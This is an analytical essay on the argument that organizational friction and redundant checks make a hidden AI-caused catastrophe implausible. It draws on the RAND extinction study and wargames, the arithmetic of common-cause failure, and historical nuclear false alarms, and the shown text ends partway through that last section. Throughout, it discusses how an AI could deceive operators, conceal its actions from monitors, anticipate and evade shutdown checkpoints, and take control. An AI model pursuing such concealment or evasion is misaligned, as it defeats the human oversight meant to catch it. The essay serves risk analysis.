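# The argument that organizational friction and redundancy make a hidden AI-caused catastrophe implausible

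## The argument and its arithmetic

The argument from organizational friction and redundancy is a sceptical position on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI). People who hold it can grant that an AI system might make a serious error, or even work against the people who run it, but they doubt that it could cause a war or mass death without anyone noticing in time. Killing on a large scale takes orders, officers, technicians, transport and weapons, and at nearly every step somebody can ask a question, refuse, or make a mistake.

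The argument concerns *hidden influence*, a narrower subject than "AI risk". Hidden influence is an AI system's effect on events when the people operating or relying on the system do not recognise it as the source. Sceptics think two features of large organizations impede such influence. *Organizational friction* is the delays, approvals, handovers, misunderstandings and physical work that come between a decision and its effect. *Redundancy* means having more than one person, sensor or system able to catch the same error. Unlike redundancy, which guards against errors, friction hinders everyone, including people trying to call off an attack.

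### The premises

No author seems to have set the argument out in full. As a chain of premises it goes roughly like this:

1. A catastrophe needs many separate acts by many people.
2. Each of those acts has to pass checks before it takes effect.
3. The checks fail independently of one another.
4. Interference leaves traces, and people notice them and attribute them to the right cause.
5. People then have enough time to act on what they have noticed.

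If all five premises hold, hidden influence will almost always hit an obstacle before it causes mass death. A sceptic does not need every premise to hold fully. For example, checks that share a weakness may still be enough if somebody notices the problem with days to spare. A critic of the argument has to describe a realistic situation in which several premises fail together.

A scenario study by the research organisation RAND, which looked for ways AI could cause human extinction, tests the premise that a catastrophe would require many acts. Critics reply that even if this premise is true, other people have already performed most of those acts in a crisis. An AI system would then need only *marginal influence*, meaning the ability to make an outcome somewhat more likely in a situation others created. The false report about a Chinese ship in 2026 and some historians' claim that wars are never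 accidental are both relevant to this reply.

A secretly sponsored opioid alert in medical records software and the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, both had to get past trained professionals. The worry in such settings is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's output and overlook what it does not flag. Experiments on human and AI checkers test their independence more directly, because researchers can count *correlated errors*, the mistakes that different checkers tend to make on the same cases.

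The cases that bear on the premise about traces are Stuxnet (a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges), Therac-25 (a radiotherapy machine that overdosed patients) and the unintended actions that Anthropic's model Claude took on real websites. The danger here is *misattribution*, which means noticing that something is wrong but blaming the wrong cause. If an engineer replaces a working part because the software gave false information about it, noticing the anomaly has not made the engineer any safer.

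The nuclear false alarms of 1979 to 1995 and the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010 test the premise that there is time to catch a mistake. That depends on the *decision window*, the time between a warning or recommendation and the moment when acting on it becomes irreversible or too late. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, writes that AI is accelerating military operations and that the most serious long-term risk is integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. If she is right, the premise is weakest where a mistake would do the most harm.

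### Error, sabotage and intent

Hidden influence can arise in three ways, and the premises hold better against some than others. In hidden error, nobody intends harm, but a system has a fault and people act on its output without knowing. In hidden human sabotage, a person secretly corrupts the system or pays someone to bias it. In hidden AI intent, the system pursues an aim that its operators did not give it and conceals this from them.

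A fault can cause harm without accomplices if twenty people rely on the same wrong output, each doing their job properly as far as they can tell. Unlike a fault, a saboteur can plan, studying the checks to look for a gap they share. An AI system with its own aims might do that too, and might change its approach after a failure, but it would need people or machines to do the physical work, and each person it involves is a possible witness.

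So an argument against one kind of hidden influence may not apply to another. This matters when reading the sceptics, because most of their published work is about AI systems that scheme.

### Versions in print

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) comes closest to stating the argument in full. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote it with Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, with people and organizations keeping control of it. They separate accidents, misuse and misalignment, which correspond fairly well to error, sabotage and intent. They argue that important decisions are already subject to safeguards such as safety rules and financial checks, and that a misaligned system would have to get past several of these to cause a catastrophe.

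Narayanan and Kapoor add an earlier filter. A system has to perform reliably when less is at stake before an organization involves it in consequential decisions. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal, its owners shut it down and redesign it, so it never gets to run anything important.

That filter should remove systems that are plainly erratic or literal-minded. It is less clear whether it would remove a system whose fault appears only under rare conditions, or one that behaves well only while the stakes are low. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the second case, known as deceptive alignment, and regard it as an engineering problem. They argue that defenders can examine a system's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and rely on further defences downstream. Relying on downstream defences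 is another appeal to redundancy, and its value depends on how independent those defences are.

They make some concessions that bear directly on the premises. They do not want a human to approve every action an AI system takes, because in most settings the human would end up approving actions without scrutiny or the system would lose out to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring, tight access rights, fail-safes that return a system to a safe state, and circuit breakers that stop it automatically. They also grant that harm can be very difficult to attribute. Investigators can usually trace the harm from a car crash to the product, but researchers still dispute what harm social media algorithms have done. They exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and dynamics of its own.

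This last exclusion matters because war is the friction argument's main example. Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, based a reply on it in Lawfare, arguing that civilian institutions may be adopting AI slowly but armed forces are racing to adopt it. In an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* about the same article, Frazier and Sullivan (2026) attribute the difference to strategic competition, which rewards speed. Unlike civilian institutions, armed forces have no regulator that can make their rivals wait.

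Persuasion is also disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If true, this would protect the human checks from manipulation. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that their predictions about persuasion and forecasting are already false or soon will be. The dispute hardly matters for hidden error, because an operator who trusts a wrong reading can act against their own interests without being persuaded to, while believing the action serves them.

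The later statements keep the position but attach conditions. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, holds that the framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems). Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect human and organizational change to set the pace. They call institutions an important source of stability, but say that these need "serious reforms" to keep serving their purpose. The need for reform matters to the argument because those institutions supply many of its checks.

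In the 2024 essay *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee compares the film *The Imitation Game* with the history behind it. The film shows Alan Turing breaking the German Enigma cipher with about six colleagues, but thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, and hundreds more built the codebreaking machines across several factories. Lee thinks stories of AI doom make the same mistake by giving one brilliant mind the work of a large organization. He adds that there will be many copies of any powerful AI system, so people can use theirs against a rogue one, and that humans can keep making the strategic choices while AI handles the tactical ones.

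Lee makes a good case for the first premise, that large undertakings require many people, but does not discuss hidden influence or whether checks fail independently. His point about copies could even weaken the sceptic's argument. Two copies of a model that serve different customers and never communicate may still have the same blind spots, because they came from the same training. Using one to check the other would then add less protection than it appears to.

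Adam Elkus makes the friction argument most directly in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023). He takes the term "friction" from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who used it for the things that disrupt any plan, such as false information, machine breakdowns, and unexpected actions by other people. In Elkus's view, doom scenarios subject humans to friction but exempt the machine, even though a machine without a body would depend on people for everything. His human example is Vladimir Putin's plan to invade Ukraine in 2022. Putin prepared it nearly alone and needed accurate reports on how Ukrainians would respond, but he got what Elkus calls a "recursive chain of bullshit", which ran from informants through spies and senior officers up to him.

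This is a persuasive argument against masterminds but a much weaker one against catastrophe. Friction ruined Putin's plan, but the invasion went ahead and a great many people died. Errors that stop an agent from getting the outcome it wants can themselves cause a disaster. Each layer in the chain of reports was also a check on the one below, but every layer failed in the same direction because each faced the same pressure to please. Elkus says that his objections do not "decisively refute" the scenarios.

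### Multiplying the checks

None of these authors puts a number on the protection. The usual way to calculate one goes back to political scientist Martin Landau's 1969 article "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap". Landau opens with an airliner that had a faulty rudder, which the pilot landed by using other features of the aircraft. He concludes that a commercial airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system". He wanted public administration to learn from this, since he thought the duplication that efficiency experts saw as waste could catch mistakes.

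The calculation multiplies the failure rates of independent parts. Farnam Street, a website on decision-making, gives an example from another political scientist, Jonathan Bendor, of a car with separate braking circuits. If each circuit fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, two circuits fail together one time in 100, and three one time in 1,000. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes Landau's general conclusion that it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability". In the braking example, each new circuit costs about as much as the last but divides the failure rate by ten again.

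Now take five checks on an AI system's output, each of which misses 10% of the errors that reach it. These are mediocre checks. The chance that all five miss the same error is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. A sceptic can then go on multiplying, since a catastrophe needs many acts and each act faces checks of its own. After a few more steps the probability is so small that it hardly seems worth discussing, and much of the argument's intuitive force comes from here.

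The multiplication is valid only under *independent failure*, the case in which one check missing an error makes it no likelier that the next check misses it. Without that assumption the correct expression is longer:

P(all five miss) = P(1st misses) × P(2nd misses, given that the 1st missed) × P(3rd misses, given that the first two missed) × …

and so on to the fifth. Every probability after the first has to be conditional on the failures before it. The reason is that a failure carries information. If a careful reviewer has just passed a false report, that is some evidence that the report is convincing, or that the reviewer had bad data, or that everybody is in a hurry today. Each of these makes the next reviewer likelier to pass it too.

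### When the checks share a weakness

Engineers call it *common-cause failure* when several components fail at once for the same reason. For checks in an organization, that reason may be a shared source, supplier, assumption or pressure. The simplest way to calculate with it is the beta factor model, which appears in a risk-assessment handbook from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC. The model splits each component's total failure probability Q into two parts:

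Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ.

Some of a component's failures affect only that component. The rest, a fraction β of the total, come from a cause that makes every component in the group fail at once.

Suppose that, in the five-check example with Q = 0.1, a tenth of each check's failures come from a cause that defeats all five (β = 0.1). The shared cause then occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The chance that all five fail separately is 0.09 to the fifth power, about 0.000006. The sum is 0.010006, or about one in 100, which is about a thousand times the figure from simple multiplication, even though each check is as reliable as before.

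| Number of checks | No shared cause | 1% of failures shared | 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 93 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 510 | 1 in 93 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990 | 1 in 100 |

If a tenth of failures are shared, going from three checks to five barely lowers the joint failure rate, and fifty checks would do no better than five. The shared cause sets a floor of βQ, which can be lowered only by reducing the shared cause. Even if just one failure in ten thousand is shared, the joint rate for five checks is double what it would be if none were.

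In the 10% column, the first check misses 10% of errors. The second misses 18% of the errors that the first missed. Of the errors that every earlier check missed, the third misses 59%, the fourth 94% and the fifth 99%. An error that gets past three checks is nearly always of a kind that none of the checks can detect.

The practical effect depends on how many dangerous errors there are to catch. Suppose, for illustration, that a large organization's AI systems produce a thousand a year. If the checks fail independently, one error gets through per century, but if a tenth of their failures are shared, ten get through every year. Both figures understate the risk from sabotage, because they are averages over whatever errors happen to arise, whereas a saboteur who has found the shared weakness will send through only what the checks cannot detect.

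The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause defeats either all of the components or none. For its own plant models, the NRC prefers a method that estimates separately how often two, three or more components fail together. The handbook recommends the beta factor mainly for cases where data are scarce, as they are here. Nobody has measured β for a military headquarters, and the value of a tenth is only an illustration.

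Aviation at least offers data on whether the effect is real. R.G.W. Cherry & Associates' *Common Cause Failures* (2008), a course for safety engineers, compares the multiplication rule with the service record of an airliner that had three electrical generating channels. Each channel failed about 9.5 times in 10,000 flights. Multiplying those rates gives a loss of all three in fewer than one flight in a billion, but the actual frequency was several hundred times higher. Under the beta factor model, that gap would arise if well under 0.1% of a channel's failures had a cause shared by all three.

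The same record also supports the sceptic, because redundancy worked well on that aircraft. Total failures were several hundred times more common than the simple formula implies, but they were still very rare, more than a thousand times rarer than failures of a single channel. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) similarly conclude that redundant components in general rarely fail independently, but that adding one usually makes the system less likely to fail.

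The engineering literature also describes how independence breaks down, and some of the mechanisms apply fairly directly to offices and command posts. The NRC handbook lists shared service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. For people checking an AI system, rough equivalents would be a shared workload, crisis, software supplier and training course. Variety helps, but components that differ in one respect can still fail in the same way. In 1998 a nuclear plant lost auxiliary pumps with two different kinds of motor because the packing in both had failed.

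R.G.W. Cherry & Associates describe two further mechanisms. In a cascade, the failure of one channel puts more load on the others and makes them more likely to fail, as when a team loses a member and the rest have to rush. In the second mechanism, every channel depends on a single element that nobody thought of as part of the system. For example, one flight crew switched off all of an aircraft's generators because a meter showed the electrical frequency out of tolerance. The generators were working, but they all relied on the same faulty frequency meter.

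That incident is probably the closest of these to hidden influence by an AI system. The crew noticed an anomaly and acted on it promptly, and in doing so they defeated several layers of redundancy themselves. It also suggests why multiplying probabilities across many acts by many people can mislead. If fifty officials each take one step towards war after seeing the same false picture of the enemy's actions, their decisions are not independent chances to stop.

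A test can also share a weakness with the system it tests. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The validation data contained the same giveaway, so validation failed to expose the weakness even though nobody had hidden anything. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves use the case to explain why hospitals and courts adopt AI slowly.

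Landau also doubted that organizations were good at finding their own mistakes. In *The arrogance of optimism*, Landau and Chisholm (1988) start from the claim that every organization is error-prone, and complain that "failures are suppressed and bearers of bad news punished". In the model's terms, fear of bringing bad news is a common cause. It acts on every layer of a hierarchy at once, so adding layers does not reduce it.

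### How added checks can backfire

In the arithmetic so far, an extra check at worst does nothing, but the political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra checks can do harm. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US government to post more guards at nuclear facilities, and Sagan warned that this could increase the risk it was meant to reduce. He gave three reasons.

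One is common-mode failure, Sagan's term for common-cause failure, where the added part may introduce the cause. For example, a new guard could be working for the thieves. The design researcher Don Norman, who summarises the paper in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), illustrates shared failure with the DC-10 airliner's three hydraulic systems. According to Downer's *When Failure is an Option* (2009), the loss of all three was considered impossible until it happened.

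People also tend to shirk when they know that others are checking too, so a lone checker's 10% miss rate may rise to 20% for each of five checkers. Even if their failures were independent, all five would then miss about one error in 3,000, which is some thirty times worse than the original calculation.

Sagan's remaining reason is overcompensation, in which an organization takes more risks because it feels safer. A command that trusts its five checks may allow less time for each, or let an AI system handle decisions that people would otherwise have made. Automation bias can produce shirking and overcompensation together, since the operator relies on the machine and pays less attention, while managers expand the machine's role because they assume the operator is checking it.

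Sagan's critics thought he had made too much of this. In *Redundancy and nuclear security*, Apostolakis (2004) considered redundancy in Sagan's sense to be of little relevance to nuclear security and recommended a risk-informed analysis of the threat instead. Bunn (2004) was more sympathetic in his reply, *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*. He described further ways that hiring guards could backfire, such as by damaging morale, and cited interviews suggesting that some US plants had seen such effects since 2001. But he insisted, as Sagan had acknowledged, that these problems don't make additional guards useless, and concluded that somebody has to think about how many to hire. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated the growth of a simple security force and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error.

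## RAND's search for a route from AI to human extinction

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in which Michael Vermeer and his co-authors Lathrop and Moon tried to work out how an AI system could kill every human. They had to specify the actions needed to cause such a catastrophe, which people on both sides of the argument tend to leave vague.

Vermeer (2025) describes the project in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American. The team, a scientist (Vermeer), an engineer and a mathematician, started out as sceptics. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. A single counterexample would refute this, so they looked for one. They asked how an AI would have to use nuclear war, pathogens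 or climate change to leave no survivors. They set aside whether an AI would want to do so, and did not count a global catastrophe or the collapse of society as extinction.

### Three possible routes

The team concluded that AI could not cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, Vermeer writes, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave some people alive. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, lists three ways the team thought AI might cause nuclear use. A government might give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI might deceive the people who make them, or it might gain control without authorization. The deception could be propaganda about an adversary or false technical data.

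This finding supports the friction argument less than it seems to. It depends on what nuclear weapons can do to a scattered population, so it holds even if every safeguard on launching them fails. We can infer almost nothing from it about how hard it would be for an AI to help start a nuclear war.

The result for pathogens was less reassuring. According to passages quoted by The Sociable, RAND's researchers could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, even a disease that spared only one person in a million would leave about 8,000. He thinks the AI's main obstacle would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves.

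The team thought that people could survive if ordinary global warming accelerated, if necessary by moving towards the poles. But they called the deliberate release of much more potent greenhouse gases on an industrial scale a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They added that it was unclear what part AI would play in such a release.

The hypothesis did not fully hold up. The RAND team ruled out one of the three routes, could not reach a conclusion on another, and found that the third could cause extinction if someone managed to carry it out. Vermeer concludes that killing everyone would be very hard for an AI but not completely impossible.

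### Four capabilities

The authors used the scenarios to identify four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. They concluded that an attempt would fail if the AI lacked any one of them.

1. It must have the objective of causing extinction.
2. It must control the key physical systems, such as weapons or factories.
3. It must be able to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough.
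4. It must be able to carry on without people to maintain it.

Friction is most relevant to the second capability, which involves the most physical work. In the pathogen scenario, for example, the authors thought an AI would need human help or generally capable robots.

Redundancy matters most for the third requirement, concealment, because each person the AI recruits might talk and each inspector might look in the right place. Concealment is especially demanding in the greenhouse gas scenario, where the AI would have to hide its intent, its actions and their effects from international monitors. But RAND treats concealment as a requirement without measuring how hard it would be, and assumes that people who noticed the project would be able to stop it.

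For the fourth capability, friction begins only after the killing has started. Power stations and data centres need staff, so the authors expect that the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. Friction and redundancy are least relevant to the first capability. Developers can run several tests for dangerous aims, but a system can have such an aim without anyone approving it or doing physical work.

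The four capabilities are also linked. An AI that was good at persuasion could use that skill to gain physical access or to find people willing to keep its machines running. Multiplying a small probability for each capability would therefore give too low a figure. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, "perhaps even unintentionally". He notes that developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous and have observed a capacity for scheming and deception.

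### Why none of the scenarios could be an accident

The Scientific American article rules out accidental extinction in every scenario, because killing the last survivors is a different task from killing most people. Once a pandemic was under way, something would have to pursue the communities that had isolated themselves. In the greenhouse gas scenario, production would have to continue on a huge scale while someone hid it. A software fault would do neither of these things, so the killing would have to be deliberate even if the AI came into existence by mistake.

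If that is right, hidden error cannot cause extinction, and only sabotage or an AI's own intent remains. But the report also says that a collapse of society would leave survivors much more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could be high even with a viable population still alive. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that extinction requires intent, because an accidental war followed by an unrelated natural disaster could end the species without anybody intending it. The claim is easier to defend if it covers only a single event.

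### What the extinction bar leaves out

A war that killed 500 million people, about 6% of humanity, would fall far short of extinction, the RAND study's standard for the AI's success. But the argument from friction and redundancy is supposed to make events like this implausible.

The list of requirements also gets much shorter if the outcome is a war on that scale rather than extinction. The AI doesn't need to function without people, because nothing has to hunt down survivors. It doesn't need the objective of extinction, or perhaps any objective, since a fault could produce the same false warning as a deliberate plot. It may not need control of physical systems either, because a government that believes the warning will use its own weapons and officers. That leaves a reduced version of the third capability, in which people believe something false and don't find out in time.

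RAND had reasons for limiting its study to extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that extinction needs its own analysis because even an unprecedented global disaster would not necessarily kill everyone. They distinguish it from irreversible civilizational collapse and from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity survives but loses any real influence over its future. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people who estimate the probability of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others use the word more broadly. A sceptic who cites the RAND study against the broader sense of doom is applying it beyond its scope.

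### Losing control first

The Existential Risk Observatory (2025), a Dutch non-profit, objects to the study on different grounds in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that RAND looked at the wrong step. People who seize power seldom do it by killing everybody in the territory they want. They show enough strength that the rest stop resisting. Once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

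The Observatory's example is the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's population of 9 million. The Observatory adds that an AI might also weaken resistance by manipulating what people believe, and could pay people to do its physical work instead of waiting for robots.

The reply does weaken one of RAND's obstacles. If people remain alive and obedient, they can keep running the power stations for as long as the AI needs to learn to do without them, so it would no longer need all four capabilities at once.

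Rotterdam is a poor model for hidden influence, though. The Dutch surrendered because they knew who was bombing them and believed that more bombing would follow. The 0.01% also leaves out the soldiers who died in the days before, and the large German army already in the country. Germany needed an enormous organization to carry out that one raid, with the friction that comes with its size, and the example doesn't show how an AI would acquire anything similar without being noticed.

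Gradual disempowerment fits the idea of a hidden catastrophe better. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how institutions could hand over more and more consequential decisions to AI until people had no realistic way to take them back. This would not require an acute disaster, and checks designed to catch errors might miss it, since each handover could be authorized and useful at the time. Sienicki and Sienicki note that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may keep the power to reverse it.

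The Observatory also noticed that the full report expressed more concern than the article about it. Of the three ways AI might bring about nuclear use, its authors considered two to be serious risks, namely deceiving the people with launch authority and gaining unauthorized control. The only reason they did not count these as extinction threats was that they thought a single nuclear winter was unlikely to kill everyone. A commenter on the reply defended RAND, saying that it had deliberately limited its scope and was not trying to reassure anyone about nuclear war. Both points seem fair, and together they suggest the report is weak evidence against catastrophes short of extinction.

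### Checkpoints for intervention

A sceptic can respond that an AI could not take control in one step either. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this response from books and press articles and call it the checkpoints for intervention argument. One source is the psychologist Steven Pinker, who advised against building a malevolent, tamperproof computer. Another is a 2023 essay by Blake Richards and co-authors, who argued that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and computer chips until the whole economy was automated. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI causing their extinction and turn off the computers. He has since said that AI could pose an existential risk, mainly through malicious use.

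In the reconstruction, a superintelligent AI can threaten humanity only after several checkpoints:

- people decide to build it;
- they give up control over the resources it needs;
- they develop a fully automated economy;
- they give it access to weapons of mass destruction;
- they fail to shut it down when it becomes dangerous.

A further premise is that people can intervene at any checkpoint they encounter. The conclusion is that humans can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

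That conclusion is about what people can do, but the friction argument depends on their doing it. They might also pass a checkpoint without recognising it. For instance, nobody is likely to vote on whether to automate the economy, because automation would happen through a very large number of purchases by separate firms.

RAND researchers have since examined the last checkpoint, shutting the AI down. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer co-authored, describes an exercise run four times with current and former US officials, analysts and others, who played the president's national security advisers. The players faced a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first they did not know who was responsible. A week later in the game, they learned that AI agents that had spread around the world had carried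 out the attack.

Everyone noticed the attack, but they couldn't agree on a response without knowing the cause. Players wanted to mobilize against China around Taiwan if China was behind it, but to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI, and they could hardly do both. Some measures made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised, but players thought the government's ability to shut down the affected systems was poor. The researchers wrote the scenario, so the exercise is no evidence that such an attack is likely. It does count against Schmidt's assumption that people will switch a system off as soon as they notice the problem.

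The checkpoints argument is also less convincing for late intervention than for early intervention. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and warns that containment may fail if an AI gains significant resources before anyone detects it. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined last resorts against an AI that had already spread worldwide, including an internet shutdown, and concluded that the existing tools were unlikely to be reliable or effective. He did not examine more local measures, which might work while the AI was still in a few places.

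### A system that anticipates the checkpoints

Swoboda and colleagues reach a similar view by different reasoning. They think checkpoints after the creation of a superintelligence are of little use because it would anticipate them. It could make money in financial markets, influence public opinion, break into military networks and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. It might also make itself so important to power grids and finance that people would be afraid to try. In the arithmetic, the system itself would be the common cause of the checkpoints' failures.

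The reply assumes a very capable AI. Swoboda and colleagues use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest", and they include planning, persuasion and manipulation among those domains. They infer that such a system would probably find ways to acquire resources without human help. A sceptic should challenge that inference, because foreseeing an obstacle is different from having the means to overcome it. A system that predicts every objection to a delivery of chips still needs somebody to make the chips. Elkus's complaint that doom scenarios exempt the machine from friction applies here too.

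A sceptic can also argue that, unless the system's abilities jumped suddenly, there was a period when it was capable enough to try something but not to succeed, and a failed attempt would give it away. The system could avoid this by waiting, but it would have to judge its own chances correctly and stay hidden while its developers test it and perhaps replace it.

Another possible answer is to block the harm itself. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an optimistic RAND paper on protecting critical infrastructure from attack by a superintelligence. If that worked, it would also protect against people who used a superintelligence maliciously, and detecting the danger early would matter less.

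Swoboda and colleagues see more promise in the first checkpoint, the decision not to build such a system, but they doubt people would use it. Developers would have to recognise that they were about to create something dangerous, but new abilities often appear unexpectedly. Competitors would then have to agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

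The dispute over later checkpoints is difficult to settle with evidence because the answer depends heavily on how capable the system is assumed to be. If it outperforms people at everything, including deception, no list of checks will look sufficient. The Existential Risk Observatory acknowledges that number crunching would do little to prove or disprove such a scenario. The sceptic's answers are stronger for a less capable system. The appeal to superior capability also doesn't apply to hidden errors, since an error can't anticipate the checks meant to catch it.

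## Nuclear false alarms from 1979 to 1995

The nuclear false alarms from 1979 to 1995 show how much checking people can do in a few minutes. American, Soviet and Russian warning systems each reported missile attacks that were not happening, and every time officers found the mistake before anybody launched in reply. None of these systems used modern AI and nobody was trying to deceive anyone, so the alarms are evidence about hidden error rather than sabotage or hidden intent.

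### Exercise data on the live screens, November 1979

NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, was the centre of the American warning network and had a command post inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. It processed data from satellites and radars and sent the results to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The Pentagon and SAC also received some of the sensor data directly.

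On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines. In *NORAD False Alarm*, White House aide William Odom (1979) passed on Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report for President Jimmy Carter. According to Brown, a simulated attack used for testing had entered the live display, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw that it did not match the data they were receiving directly. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no such missiles. An emergency conference judged the attack spurious in less than six minutes, although the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight.

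By then ten fighters had taken off, as had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated, but Daryl Kimball (2019) of the Arms Control Association writes that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown had better access to the records, but he also had reason to reassure Carter.

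Test software was running on NORAD's computers, and its output crossed into the live display in a way that nobody could reproduce. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, which *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, calls a distortion. NORAD had already asked for a separate test computer, but the request had failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, a separate test site was built for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

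### A faulty chip, June 1980

Seven months later, at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, a hardware fault caused another false alarm. Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated it for the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, then more eighteen seconds later. SAC phoned NORAD, where nobody had seen any sign of a launch. SAC still ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, because bombers on the ground have very few minutes to escape an attack.

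The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, describes what happened next. SAC's count jumped to 200, and after six minutes the display showed 2,020. The Pentagon's screens stayed clear until the twelfth minute, when they too began to show 200 missiles. Soon afterwards they showed 220 land-based missiles, all supposedly already landed.

Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data was wrong. Hart and Goldwater list three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different things.

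The cause was a failing chip that cost 46 cents. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a filler message in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the missile counts. The chip turned some of the zeros into 2s. NORAD's own screens showed nothing unusual because they received their data by another route. NORAD also had no display of the messages it was sending out.

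Near the end of the incident, the Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Standing procedures required Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for takeoff when a conference at that level was called, and the plane took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

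On 6 June the error came back while NORAD was running the system in the same configuration to find the fault. A program meant to catch the error did not do so immediately, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Brown told Carter that he considered the situation very serious. He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

A well-known story probably describes the June alarm. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, writes in his memoir that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to phone the president, a third call told him that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but Kimball puts it at 3 a.m. on 3 June 1980. The June date fits the hour of the alarm better, and 2,200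 is the sort of number the chip produced. If so, the White House heard about the alarm before it heard about the officers' doubts.

### Petrov and the Soviet satellites, September 1983

Early on 26 September 1983, the new Soviet satellite system Oko reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer on duty. An account by the London think tank Chatham House, drawn mainly from interviews with Petrov, describes how he tried to verify the report.

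The system gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov checked readings from other satellites in the same system, and they matched. Poor weather prevented visual confirmation. Ground radar showed nothing, but Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* notes that it would have picked up real missiles only some minutes later. The lack of a radar detection was therefore weak evidence against an attack when Petrov had to report.

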